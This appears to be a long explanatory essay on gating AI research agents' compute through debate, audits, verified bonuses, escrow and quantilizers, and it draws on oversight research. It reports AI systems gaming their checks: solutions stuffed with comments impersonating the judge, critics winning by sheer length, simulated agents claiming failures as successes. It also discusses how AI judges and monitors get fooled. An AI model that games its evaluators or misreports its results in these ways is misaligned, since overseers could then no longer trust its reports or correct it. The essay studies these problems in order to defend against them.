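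### Dividing work into parts that people can check

A manager who can't judge a whole report may be able to judge its parts. The agent would break its main claim into smaller ones, and break those down again until a person can check each one in a few minutes. The claim that a method saves 8 percent might rest on four others: both versions trained on the same data, both reached the same accuracy, the timing covered the whole run, and repeated runs gave similar results. The claim about timing might rest on particular lines in a log.

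The manager's judgment then depends less on how polished the full report is. But checking every part still doesn't reveal what the agent left out, for example that the new method needs twice as much memory.

The number of parts also grows quickly. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument has four levels below the main claim, the bottom level has 10,000 claims. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 833 hours. If one is false and the manager checks 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 0.2 percent. Small error rates also compound. If each of 100 necessary claims has an independent 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 37 percent.

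### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting an opponent choose which part to check. Two equally capable AI systems argue about a claim, and a human picks the winner. For the March report, a debate might go as follows:

1. The research agent claims that its method cuts training costs by 8 percent.
2. An opponent, which gains if the claim fails, objects that the baseline used an outdated software library.
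3. The agent replies that both versions used the same library and points to the logs.
4. The opponent claims that one line of the baseline's log shows an older version.
5. The manager reads that line and decides who wins.

The manager has settled one narrow question without reading the rest of the report. An agent that expects its opponent to find any flaw will tend to make only claims it can defend. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the 2018 proposal came with a proof that a judge with limited computing power can use such debates to settle much more complex problems. The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

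In debate, an opponent challenges the agent's claims, and the company would release GPU-hours only for claims that survive. The company would also have to reward the opponent for finding flaws, since otherwise the opponent would have no reason to look. That reward can be gamed too, because an opponent that earns hours when the agent loses can gain from a false objection as well as a true one.

### Obfuscated arguments

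A dishonest debater can win by hiding its mistake where neither side can find it. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in her experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers.

Suppose a number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, and the agent claims that it is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a practical amount of time. The agent divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. If it picks a range, the agent divides that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. The opponent eventually asks about a number that isn't a factor, and the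 judge wrongly declares the agent the winner.

Research reports can fail in the same way. A careful experiment that contradicts an argument with 1,000 plausible steps is good evidence that a step is wrong, but an opponent that can't find the step would still lose the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reply is to let the opponent express uncertainty. They call the two debaters the prover and the estimator. The debate proceeds as follows:

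1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the smaller claims.
4. The prover chooses one of them and declares its probability too high, too low or about right.
5. The prover and the estimator repeat the process for that claim until they reach one that a human can judge.

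In the last round, the prover's reward is a(o − p), where p is the estimator's probability, o is 1 if the human finds the claim true and 0 if not, and a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator receives the negative of this. In earlier rounds, the same formula compares the estimator's previous probability with an outcome drawn from its new probabilities, so the estimator loses if its estimates are inconsistent in a way the prover can predict.

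Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and declares 90 percent too low, it gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, so its average reward is zero. The main claim needs all ten to be true, so the estimator can maintain that the main claim is certainly false and no longer has to find the flaw.

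### What the prover-estimator method assumes

The same freedom lets a dishonest estimator attack a good argument. Suppose the prover knows that all ten claims are true. The estimator can still give each one a 90 percent probability and label the conclusion false. The prover can show that any single claim is true, but it gains only 0.1 by doing so. The protocol cannot reliably tell this case from the obfuscated one, and it is designed to reject both.

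Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments whose conclusions aren't too sensitive to errors in their parts. Suppose the answer to each smaller question is wrong with a probability of at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with a probability of at most ρε. A conclusion that needs all of ten claims has a ρ of 10, because the errors could all occur at different times, which would make the conclusion wrong with a probability of 10ε.

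Evidence from many sources is more stable. If 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, at least two of the eight must be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 if 800 of 1,200 studies were favourable, while a chain of 1,200 necessary claims would have a ρ of 1,200. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal also grows roughly with ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, ρᵈ is 64 for a ρ of 4 and 1,000 for a ρ of 10.

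Good arguments must be stable to win, but debate can stop bad arguments whether or not they are stable. A research agent with a correct but delicate argument will lose the debate and get no hours, which is a safer error than granting hours for a bad argument. Mathematical proofs are typically delicate in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for less exact evidence.

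The other assumptions are also demanding. An honest prover must know the correct answer to every smaller question its argument raises. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the bound on how much more grows about eightfold with each additional claim per level, so the number of claims must stay small. Training must reach an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for every report. Most importantly for a gate, the proof assumes that the human's answer in the last round is correct. If the manager makes systematic mistakes about small claims too, the debate can favour whichever side benefits from them.

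Brown-Cohen and colleagues have not tested the method on language models. The first version of their paper used a flawed definition of stability, which invalidated the main theorem. Three new coauthors found and corrected the error.

### Experiments with human judges

The first experiments with AI debaters gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. That same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains when judges had the same information as the debaters. The research manager's situation falls between these two, since the agent's logs are available but nobody has time to read them all.

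Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simpler forms of help in a more natural situation, where people know an AI's answer and that it is usually right. In one experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of a version of GPT-4 that got 75 percent of them right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

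In Recchia and colleagues' other experiment, people checked the model's long answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. A manager who spends a day looking into a false report may therefore become more willing to fund it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more optimistic study from 2022, in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. A simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model could explain part of their earlier success. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

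The largest recent test of debate is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The table shows how often they were right.

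| What the judges saw or did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AIs debating | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

A report in which the agent argues for itself resembles the first row, where the arguments didn't help. Debate did help, but guessing between two options would be right half the time, so 57.6 percent is still a weak basis for a grant. The debate group also had more room to improve, because its judges started well below 50 percent, while those who heard only one side started slightly above it.

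Voting worked better than discussion, because judges gained nothing further from talking to one another after the debate. Judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy. Of the 28 percent who were at least 85 percent confident after the debate, 75 percent were right. If an AI received resources only when judges were this confident, most work would be left undecided and about a quarter of the remaining judgments would still be wrong.

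Style can affect who wins a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Persuasive writing styles moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. They kept only debates in which the style changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such styles may be smaller. But an agent under pressure to win would also tend to keep the styles that changed judges' verdicts.

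### As the agent gets further ahead

None of these studies measured how people perform as the AI becomes steadily more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studied the effect of increasing capability using AI models as both the overseer and the system being overseen. It measured performance with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In chess, a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about 91 percent of the available points. The study modelled nested oversight, in which trusted models supervise a stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises the next.

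When the supervised system was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia (a game in which some players hide their roles), 10.0 percent in a game about back doors in computer code, and 9.4 percent in a game called Wargames. All four rates were lower when the supervised systems were stronger still. These figures come from particular games and a theoretical model, so they aren't predictions for a research manager. But they suggest that a company should retest its check whenever it replaces the agent with a better one, because a check that worked on the old agent's reports may fail on the new one's.

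### Debate under optimisation pressure

A check that controls access to resources must stay reliable when agents are trying to pass it. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training a model to win a weaker AI judge's approval for its solutions to mathematics problems. In the ordinary version, the judge scored each solution directly, while in the debate version it first read a critic's reply. The same model wrote both the solutions and the replies, and the critic's reward rose as the solution's reward fell. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

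In the ordinary version, the judge's scores kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. After 60 percent of training, almost every solution contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With debate, the judge remained much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solutions stayed near their peak accuracy of 74.7 percent. The peak was 72.6 percent without debate and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. For a company that can't measure accuracy, the stability matters more than debate's small gain in peak accuracy, because the company wouldn't know when to stop the ordinary training.

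The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and without a word limit it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues expect this to be the normal outcome unless designers restrict the players. They limited critiques to 150 words, which worked but made subtle errors harder to explain. Even then, instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had little effect, and late in training it rarely conceded.

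The research manager could easily adopt the word limit, but rewarding the critic is harder. If the critic earns GPU-hours only when the manager rejects a report, it has the same incentive to object to everything. If it earns them only when its objections are true, the company needs some other way to check whether they are.

### AI judges in place of the manager

The manager could also leave the decision to an AI judge, which can read every page of every report and rerun the arithmetic. Such judges may know far more than the manager. In Carro and colleagues' study, five commercial models answered 85 to 93 percent of the questions correctly before seeing any debate.

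Debate improved these judges much less than it improved people. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The other three barely changed or improved too little to rule out chance. Debate may not help much when the judge already knows the answer.

An AI judge's main weakness is that it may share the agent's mistakes, since models learn from similar text and often from similar training methods. Suppose 50 of an agent's 100 errors come from a misconception that the judge shares. If the judge catches 80 percent of the other errors and none of the shared ones, 60 errors remain. A company that tests the judge only on errors it planted itself might measure a catch rate of 80 percent and miss the problem. The judge and model that Kenton and colleagues used were similar in this way, and they warn that a person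 overseeing a far more capable AI might fail in quite different ways.

Using several judges helps more if they are different. Carro and colleagues set up panels of AI judges and instructed about half of each panel to hold a false belief. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models and given different personas. In panels of seven copies of one model, it went from 51 to 48 percent, which could be chance. The copies tended to follow the majority, and outnumbered copies gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The false beliefs came from instructions, so the result may not apply to mistakes that models make on their own.

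AI judges can also leave the manager with a contradiction that only an expert could resolve. When the mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, a proof that another OpenAI model had produced, the model called it "a serious hallucination".

The company also has to decide how much compute to give the judge. Suppose the judge gets more compute for agreeing with the manager's past decisions, and the manager missed flaws in 20 of 100 old reports. A judge that catches the flaws in all 20 agrees with the manager on at most 80 reports, while one that imitates the manager perfectly agrees on all 100. The company would give more compute to the imitator, which adds nothing to the manager's knowledge. If it instead rewarded the judge for each flaw reported, it would encourage false alarms.

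A second AI judge could assess the first, but then the company would have to decide how to reward the second. Each additional judge can also introduce errors. If three judges in a chain each have a 90 percent chance of working properly, and their failures are independent, the chain works about 73 percent of the time.

The company could instead give the judge a fixed number of GPU-hours, so that the judge gains no compute by approving or rejecting a report. But if the company replaces judges whose verdicts the manager dislikes, it will still select for judges that repeat the manager's mistakes.

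## Verification, audits, delayed payment and caps

Besides using better judges, the company can improve a resource gate by changing which claims it checks, how it punishes false ones, when it pays, and how strongly the grant depends on the rating. Each of these changes costs money, takes time or reduces the amount of work that gets done.

### Checking claims before the grant

Suppose two research agents want the same 10,000 GPU-hours. Each agent knows what its project would be worth to the company, but the manager doesn't. An engineer can find out, at a cost. If the manager gave the hours to whichever agent claimed more, both would claim the maximum. If the engineer checked the winner every time, lying would be pointless, but the company would pay for a check every month.

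Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, worked out the best rule for this problem. The manager chooses one favoured agent and a threshold, and subtracts the cost of a check from each agent's claim to get a net claim. Then:

1. If every other agent's net claim is below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the hours without a check.
2. If any other agent's net claim is above the threshold, the manager checks the agent with the highest net claim, which may be the favoured one. That agent gets the hours if its claim is true.

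Suppose each project is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100,000, and checking costs $8,000 for agent A and $2,000 for agent B. An agent's net claim is its claim minus the cost of checking it. The best rule then favours A and gives it the hours unchecked whenever B's net claim is below $32,000, which means B claims less than $34,000. If B claims $60,000 and A claims $70,000, the manager checks A, because A's net claim of $62,000 is higher than B's $58,000. If A claims only $63,000, its net claim falls to $55,000, so B gets the hours although A's project is better.

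Neither agent gains by lying. If B exaggerates to get over the threshold, it must pass a check to win, and its false claim would fail that check. A's claim doesn't affect who wins while B is below the threshold, and once B is above it, A must also pass a check to win.

The threshold v is the point at which the manager gains as much from trusting A blindly as from asking for its claim and checking the winner:

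E[V_A] = E[max(V_A − c_A, v)]

Here V_A is the value of A's project and c_A is the cost of checking it. The same formula gives B a threshold of only $18,000, and it is best to favour the agent with the higher threshold.

| Rule | Average value to the company, after the cost of checks |
|---|---|
| Choose at random, with no checks | $50,000 |
| Always check the highest net claim | $61,800 |
| Favoured-agent rule | $63,500 |
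| The manager knows both values for free | $66,700 |

Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that no other rule does better on average if the values are independent, the checks are perfectly accurate and the manager keeps to the rule. Their rule removes the adversarial Goodhart effect of false claims. It does less to prevent honest mistakes, which arise because a research agent often doesn't know what its project is worth. If the engineer also overlooks the bug in the baseline, the check will confirm a false claim.

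### Random audits and penalties

Checking before every contested grant may take too long, so the manager could instead audit a random sample of reports afterwards and penalise false ones. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in 1968, assuming that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. If an agent gains 1,000 GPU-hours from each false report and is penalised 5,000 for each one detected, lying leaves it worse off on average once the manager catches more than 20 percent of false reports. Raising the penalty to 20,000 hours lowers that threshold to 5 percent.

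Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, add that the auditor has incentives too. In their model, a solver produces answers and an auditor decides whether to challenge them. When the solver is nearly always honest, audits cost effort and find nothing, so the auditor stops, and then dishonesty pays again. The two sides balance when

- audit rate = gain from misbehaving / (reward for a good verdict − reward for a bad verdict)
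- honesty rate = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

A heavier penalty for the solver therefore lowers the audit rate at the balance point and leaves the honesty rate unchanged. Suppose an auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 2 for each audit and loses another 5 for a false alarm. The honesty rate is then 8/15, or 53 percent. If the reward for a catch rises to 100, the honesty rate is 93 percent. The company can avoid this problem by requiring audits of a fixed share of reports, chosen at random, regardless of what recent audits have found. It still has to make sure the auditor looks carefully.

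The balance point is unstable in the model, so Agarwal and colleagues tested rewards that change over time. They trained two small coding models. One wrote a program or declined the task, and the other, the auditor, could write a test to break the program. After each of 80 rounds, software chose the next set of rewards from eight options, based on how well earlier choices had worked. The share of attempts that produced a wrong program fell from 62 to 29 percent. With fixed rewards or without a trained auditor, it ended at about 60 to 62 percent.

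Part of this improvement came from declining tasks. On 400 new problems, the model gave a wrong program 57 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a model trained with a fixed reward for correctness. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the fixed-reward model. It also scored worse than the untrained model on a measure of the researchers' preferences, which included a small credit for declining. The researchers ran each method only once, and they could test every program for correctness, which a research manager usually can't do.

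A penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if it affects the agent's decisions or training. In this experiment, the penalties changed the models' weights, so the models didn't need to care about them. If the company deducts 5,000 GPU-hours from an agent that has fixed weights and no interest in compute, the agent will write the same kind of report next month. The deduction still limits how much compute the agent can waste, and the company can replace agents that fail audits. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues more broadly that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

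The right penalty can also be too large to collect. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes fining employees who approve faulty AI work, and shows that the fine times the probability of an audit should equal the damage. If a false report costs the company $50,000 and the manager audits one report in ten, the fine should be $500,000. For an agent whose monthly compute is worth $20,000, that is more than two years' supply, and the company may replace the agent long before then. Auditing half of the reports would reduce the fine to $100,000 but take the manager five times as much work. Either way, the penalty should apply to false claims, not honest failures.

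### A contract that pays in compute credits

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a contract for an AI agent that works for one person over a long period. The agent receives compute credits in three accounts. A base budget lets it do its work, and a bonus stays in escrow until someone verifies the result. A reserve becomes available only if the agent stays for a minimum number of reviews.

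A good record also earns the agent more authority, on a scale from reading files to spending money. The highest level still requires human approval for each action. For every task, software chooses the model, thinking time, memory, permissions and amount of verification. It also selects audits at random so the agent can't predict them.

Su says that an incentive must change what the agent can do or what it receives. A budget the agent cannot spend changes neither, and mentioning a bonus in the prompt can change only what the agent believes.

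Su tested four arrangements in a simulation, running each one 20 times with 3,000 tasks per run. Value per unit of resources is the value of successful tasks divided by the resources used, counting computation, delay and verification.

| Arrangement | Real success | False claims, as a share of all tasks | False claims, as a share of claimed successes | Value per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
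| Fixed settings, no bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% | 38% | 7.1 |
| Bonus for claimed success, no verification | 54.7% | 33.3% | 38% | 7.1 |
| Bonus for verified success | 63.2% | 14.8% | 19% | 5.1 |
| Full mechanism | 81.1% | 11.5% | 12% | 16.7 |

The bonus on unverified claims did not change real success by more than the margin of error. Su reports that the full mechanism cut the gaming rate from 0.333 to 0.115. Su defines that rate as a share of claimed successes, but the reported figures equal the gap between claimed and real success, so they appear to be shares of all tasks. The fourth column gives the rates recalculated as shares of claimed successes.

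These results depend heavily on what Su built into the simulator. A formula set the simulated agent's probability of overclaiming, so the agent didn't discover gaming on its own. That probability was 82 percent with no verification and 3 percent when verification was strongest and the task was easiest to check. Su also gave the agent a built-in preference for effort only under the full mechanism. By the simulator's formula, that preference accounts for more than half of the agent's average effort there.

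When Su removed verification from the full mechanism, false claims rose only from 11.5 to 13.7 percent of tasks. Most of the fall in false claims came from giving difficult tasks better models and more authority, which left fewer failures to misreport. The agent reported about 73 percent of its failures as successes under the fixed settings and still about 61 percent under the full mechanism. Raising the bonus by half or cutting it by a third had no detectable effect on value per unit of resources.

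Su then ran 240 trials with two real models on 60 short tasks, such as finding a common free slot in several calendars. Telling the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success had no detectable effect. Giving the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with more thinking time, and allowing one retry after a failure, raised success on the calendar tasks from 60 to 100 percent. The combination cost 4.8 times as much across all tasks.

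The real models almost never gamed the measure; the figures imply one false claim in 240 trials. This is mildly encouraging, but the tasks were short and software checked every answer. Su also didn't reward the models with compute credits, so the trials did not test the contract itself. The work is a single-author preprint, and Su makes no claims about deployed products.

### How much several checks can guarantee

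Su also offers a simple bound on gaming. Suppose each of several independent checks catches a false claim with probability s, which may differ from check to check. Then

gaming rate ≤ (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ)

With two checks that each miss half of all false claims, the bound is 25 percent, the product of the two miss rates. But that product is the probability that a false claim passes both checks, which isn't the same as the probability that a claim is false given that it passed.

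Suppose the research agent attempts 100 experiments and only 10 succeed. It reports all 100 as successes, because the company rejects the false claims it catches but imposes no other penalty. One check catches half of the 90 false claims, so the company accepts 55 claims, of which 45, or 82 percent, are false. This exceeds the 50 percent bound, which holds only as a share of all attempts, 45 percent of which end in an accepted false claim.

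In general, if a fraction b of attempts succeed and a fraction u of false claims survive, the false share of accepted claims is

(1 − b)u / (b + (1 − b)u)

| Checks, each catching half of false claims | Su's bound | False share of accepted claims, 10% real success | False share of accepted claims, 80% real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 69% | 6% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 53% | 3% |
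| 5 | 3.1% | 22% | 1% |

The bound holds for accepted claims if at least half of the attempts really succeed. It is least reliable for ambitious research, where most attempts fail. To work out how many funded results are false, a manager needs an estimate of the real success rate as well as the strength of the checks. A penalty that stops the agent from claiming failures as successes would also help, because the calculation assumes that it claims success after every failure.

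The checks must also fail independently, and Su acknowledges that they may not if the agent can influence which check it faces. Suppose three checks each catch 70 percent of false claims. If they fail independently, only 2.7 percent of false claims get past all three. But if 20 percent of false claims rest on a bug that none of the checks can detect, at least 20 percent get through.

### Paying after the consequences are known

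The company could also delay granting some of the compute until it knows more about a report's value. For the March report, it might grant 2,000 GPU-hours in April and hold 8,000 in escrow until engineers have used the method for six months. By then, the bug in the baseline would probably have surfaced. Delay weakens the incentive to improve presentation, because the engineers' results will count for more than the charts.

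*RLHS* (2025) tested a related idea in training by showing evaluators a simulated outcome of an AI adviser's answer before they rated it. Evaluators normally rate the answer before they know how the advice will turn out. Across three simulated advice tasks and experiments with people, the resulting advisers served users' interests better than advisers trained on immediate ratings, and users remained satisfied. The method needs no real delay, but the simulation can be wrong, especially when a decision has many later effects. An agent could then learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

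Real delay has other drawbacks. If the company replaces 10 percent of its agents each month, an agent has only a 28 percent chance of still being there in a year, so compute hours promised for then are a weak incentive. A new agent with a good idea may also lack the compute to prove itself while the hours it has earned are in escrow.

Su derives how much an agent must value the future to keep doing careful work when a verified failure would end its pay. Suppose the agent gains 8 units a month from careful work and 10 from careless work. By Su's formula, careful work is the better choice if the agent values next month's gains at least 20 percent as much as this month's. But the proof assumes that careless work always ends the pay and careful work never does. If careful work fails 10 percent of the time, careless work fails 50 percent of the time, and the company detects half of the failures,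 the minimum rises to 57 percent.

If the company grants the hours first and takes them back later, the agent may already have used most of them. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, analyse a prize that the giver can only partly take back. If the highest claim wins, the prize is in effect awarded by lottery. An agent with a weak project has almost no chance of winning honestly, so it claims the maximum and accepts the risk of losing part of the prize. Agents with average projects then have to exaggerate too, and eventually all agents exaggerate.

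To keep agents honest, the company has to give weak projects a reasonable chance of winning. If it can take back 60 percent of what the hours are worth, that chance must be at least 40 percent of a strong project's. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk show that, with many competitors, the best rule puts every strong project on a shortlist, adds some of the weak ones at random, and draws the winner by lot. If half of the projects are strong, this rule picks a strong one about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a plain lottery. If the company can take back only 25 percent, the figure falls to 57 percent.

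Delayed payment also gives an agent a reason to influence events for longer. It might persuade engineers to report savings they haven't seen, or discourage the test that would expose the bug. Some safety researchers therefore recommend the opposite approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses short-sighted training, which ignores everything that happens after a fixed time so that the agent has no incentive to make elaborate long-term plans. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which such training, combined with feedback from an overseer, prevented some forms of multi-step cheating. A company that uses escrow should keep the agent away from the people and data that determine the later payment.

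### Caps and quantilizers

A capped release rule stops rewarding judged value above a certain point. For example, the manager might grant 1,000 GPU-hours per point up to a score of 8, so that a 9 or a 10 earns no more than an 8. A cap mainly reduces the extremal effect, in which the highest ratings come from unusual work that the manager misjudges. In the earlier example with three features, the agent destroyed most of the real value to gain the last 0.02 points of its rating. A cap just below the maximum would have removed its reason to do so.

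Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk find that a cap is also part of the best rule when few agents compete for a prize that the company can only partly take back. Under this rule, the manager sets a minimum and a maximum claim, gives the prize to the agent with the highest claim, and breaks ties by lot. The limits reduce what an agent can gain by exaggerating.

The drawback of a cap is that an exceptional report earns no more than a good one. The cap also fails if the company uses uncapped scores for anything else. For example, if the company copies the agent with the highest average uncapped score each year, selection will still favour agents whose reports score 10 over those whose reports score 8.

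A quantilizer limits optimisation by choosing at random among good options. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016. It starts from a trusted distribution of options, such as drafts from a model that nobody has trained on the manager's scores. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. No option's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q, which gives a simple guarantee:

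expected harm after selection ≤ expected harm before selection / q

Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a disastrous error that always earns it the top score. For the other drafts, real value and the manager's error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The last column assumes that a disastrous draft loses the company 20 units.

| How the company picks a draft | Chance of a disastrous draft | Average value of the other drafts it picks | Average value overall |
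|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0 |
| At random from the top 50% | 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| The best of 1,000 | 63% | 2.3 | −11.8 |

Moderate selection works best here, but the right fraction depends on how common and severe the disasters are, which the company may not know. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Old human reports might provide one, but they would contain few examples of the new research the company wants from the agent.

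Many drafts will get the same score on a scale from 1 to 10. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a definition that handles these ties without an arbitrary choice. If the cut-off falls among drafts with a score of 8, the definition divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their original probabilities.

The guarantee covers only one choice. If the company picks one draft a month from the top 10 percent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 11 percent. Repeated selection is worse if the company trains the model on each round's winners. Ten rounds of keeping the top half can make an option 1,024 times as likely, about the same effect as keeping the top 0.1 percent once.

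According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, limiting the amount of optimisation would significantly reduce performance and probably isn't worthwhile as a safety measure. That seems right for work people can check well, where strong selection finds better results. It is less convincing for the research gate, because the performance the company gives up may exist only in the manager's ratings.

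### Valuable work that is hard to verify

All of these designs tend to give too few resources to work that is valuable but hard to check. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example, restated here in terms of GPU-hours. Agent A's projects are worth $100,000 on average, and checking them costs more than it could ever be worth. Agent B's projects are worth between $99,000 and $199,000, and checking them costs almost nothing. The best rule favours A, but A gets the hours only slightly more than 1 percent of the time.

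This can happen even if A often has the better project. Suppose half of A's projects are worth $200,000 and the others are worth nothing. A then has the better project half the time, but finding out when would cost too much. The company is right to give almost all the hours to B, even though A's best projects go unfunded.

The bonus needed to get careful work also rises as verification gets weaker. In Su's model, it must be at least c/(sΔ), where c is the cost of extra effort to the agent, s is the strength of verification and Δ is how much the effort raises the chance of success. Suppose the effort costs $2,000 and raises that chance by 40 percentage points. With a verification strength of 0.9, the company has to offer about $5,600. With a strength of 0.1, it has to offer $50,000, which is more than a $20,000 task is worth.

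An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that difficult work may suffer in a similar way. AI models played employees who supervised a coding agent on real software problems. Some were told to keep the agent working, and others to get a correct result at the lowest cost. The second group used less than half as many tokens, and its overall success rate was almost the same, at 48 percent. But it solved fewer of the hardest problems than the first group (25 percent compared with 40) and slightly more of the easiest (67 percent compared with 62).

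The models in this experiment followed instructions about how to supervise, so the results do not show that payment would have produced the same behaviour. The problems classed as hard were hard to solve, but not necessarily hard to check. But an agent that earns GPU-hours for verified results per unit of cost has the same reason to stop early or choose easier problems.

Delays and caps can leave other kinds of work without resources. A six-month escrow gives no credit for a negative result that becomes useful only after the six months end. A cap gives an agent no reason to risk a month on a possible breakthrough when it can get the same hours for a safe improvement.

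The company could reserve 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly GPU-hours for work that it can't check, and distribute them equally or by lottery. An agent couldn't get more of these hours by writing a more persuasive report, but it also wouldn't get more for doing better work. An agent with weak results would gain by claiming that its work can't be checked, so someone other than the agent should decide which projects qualify.
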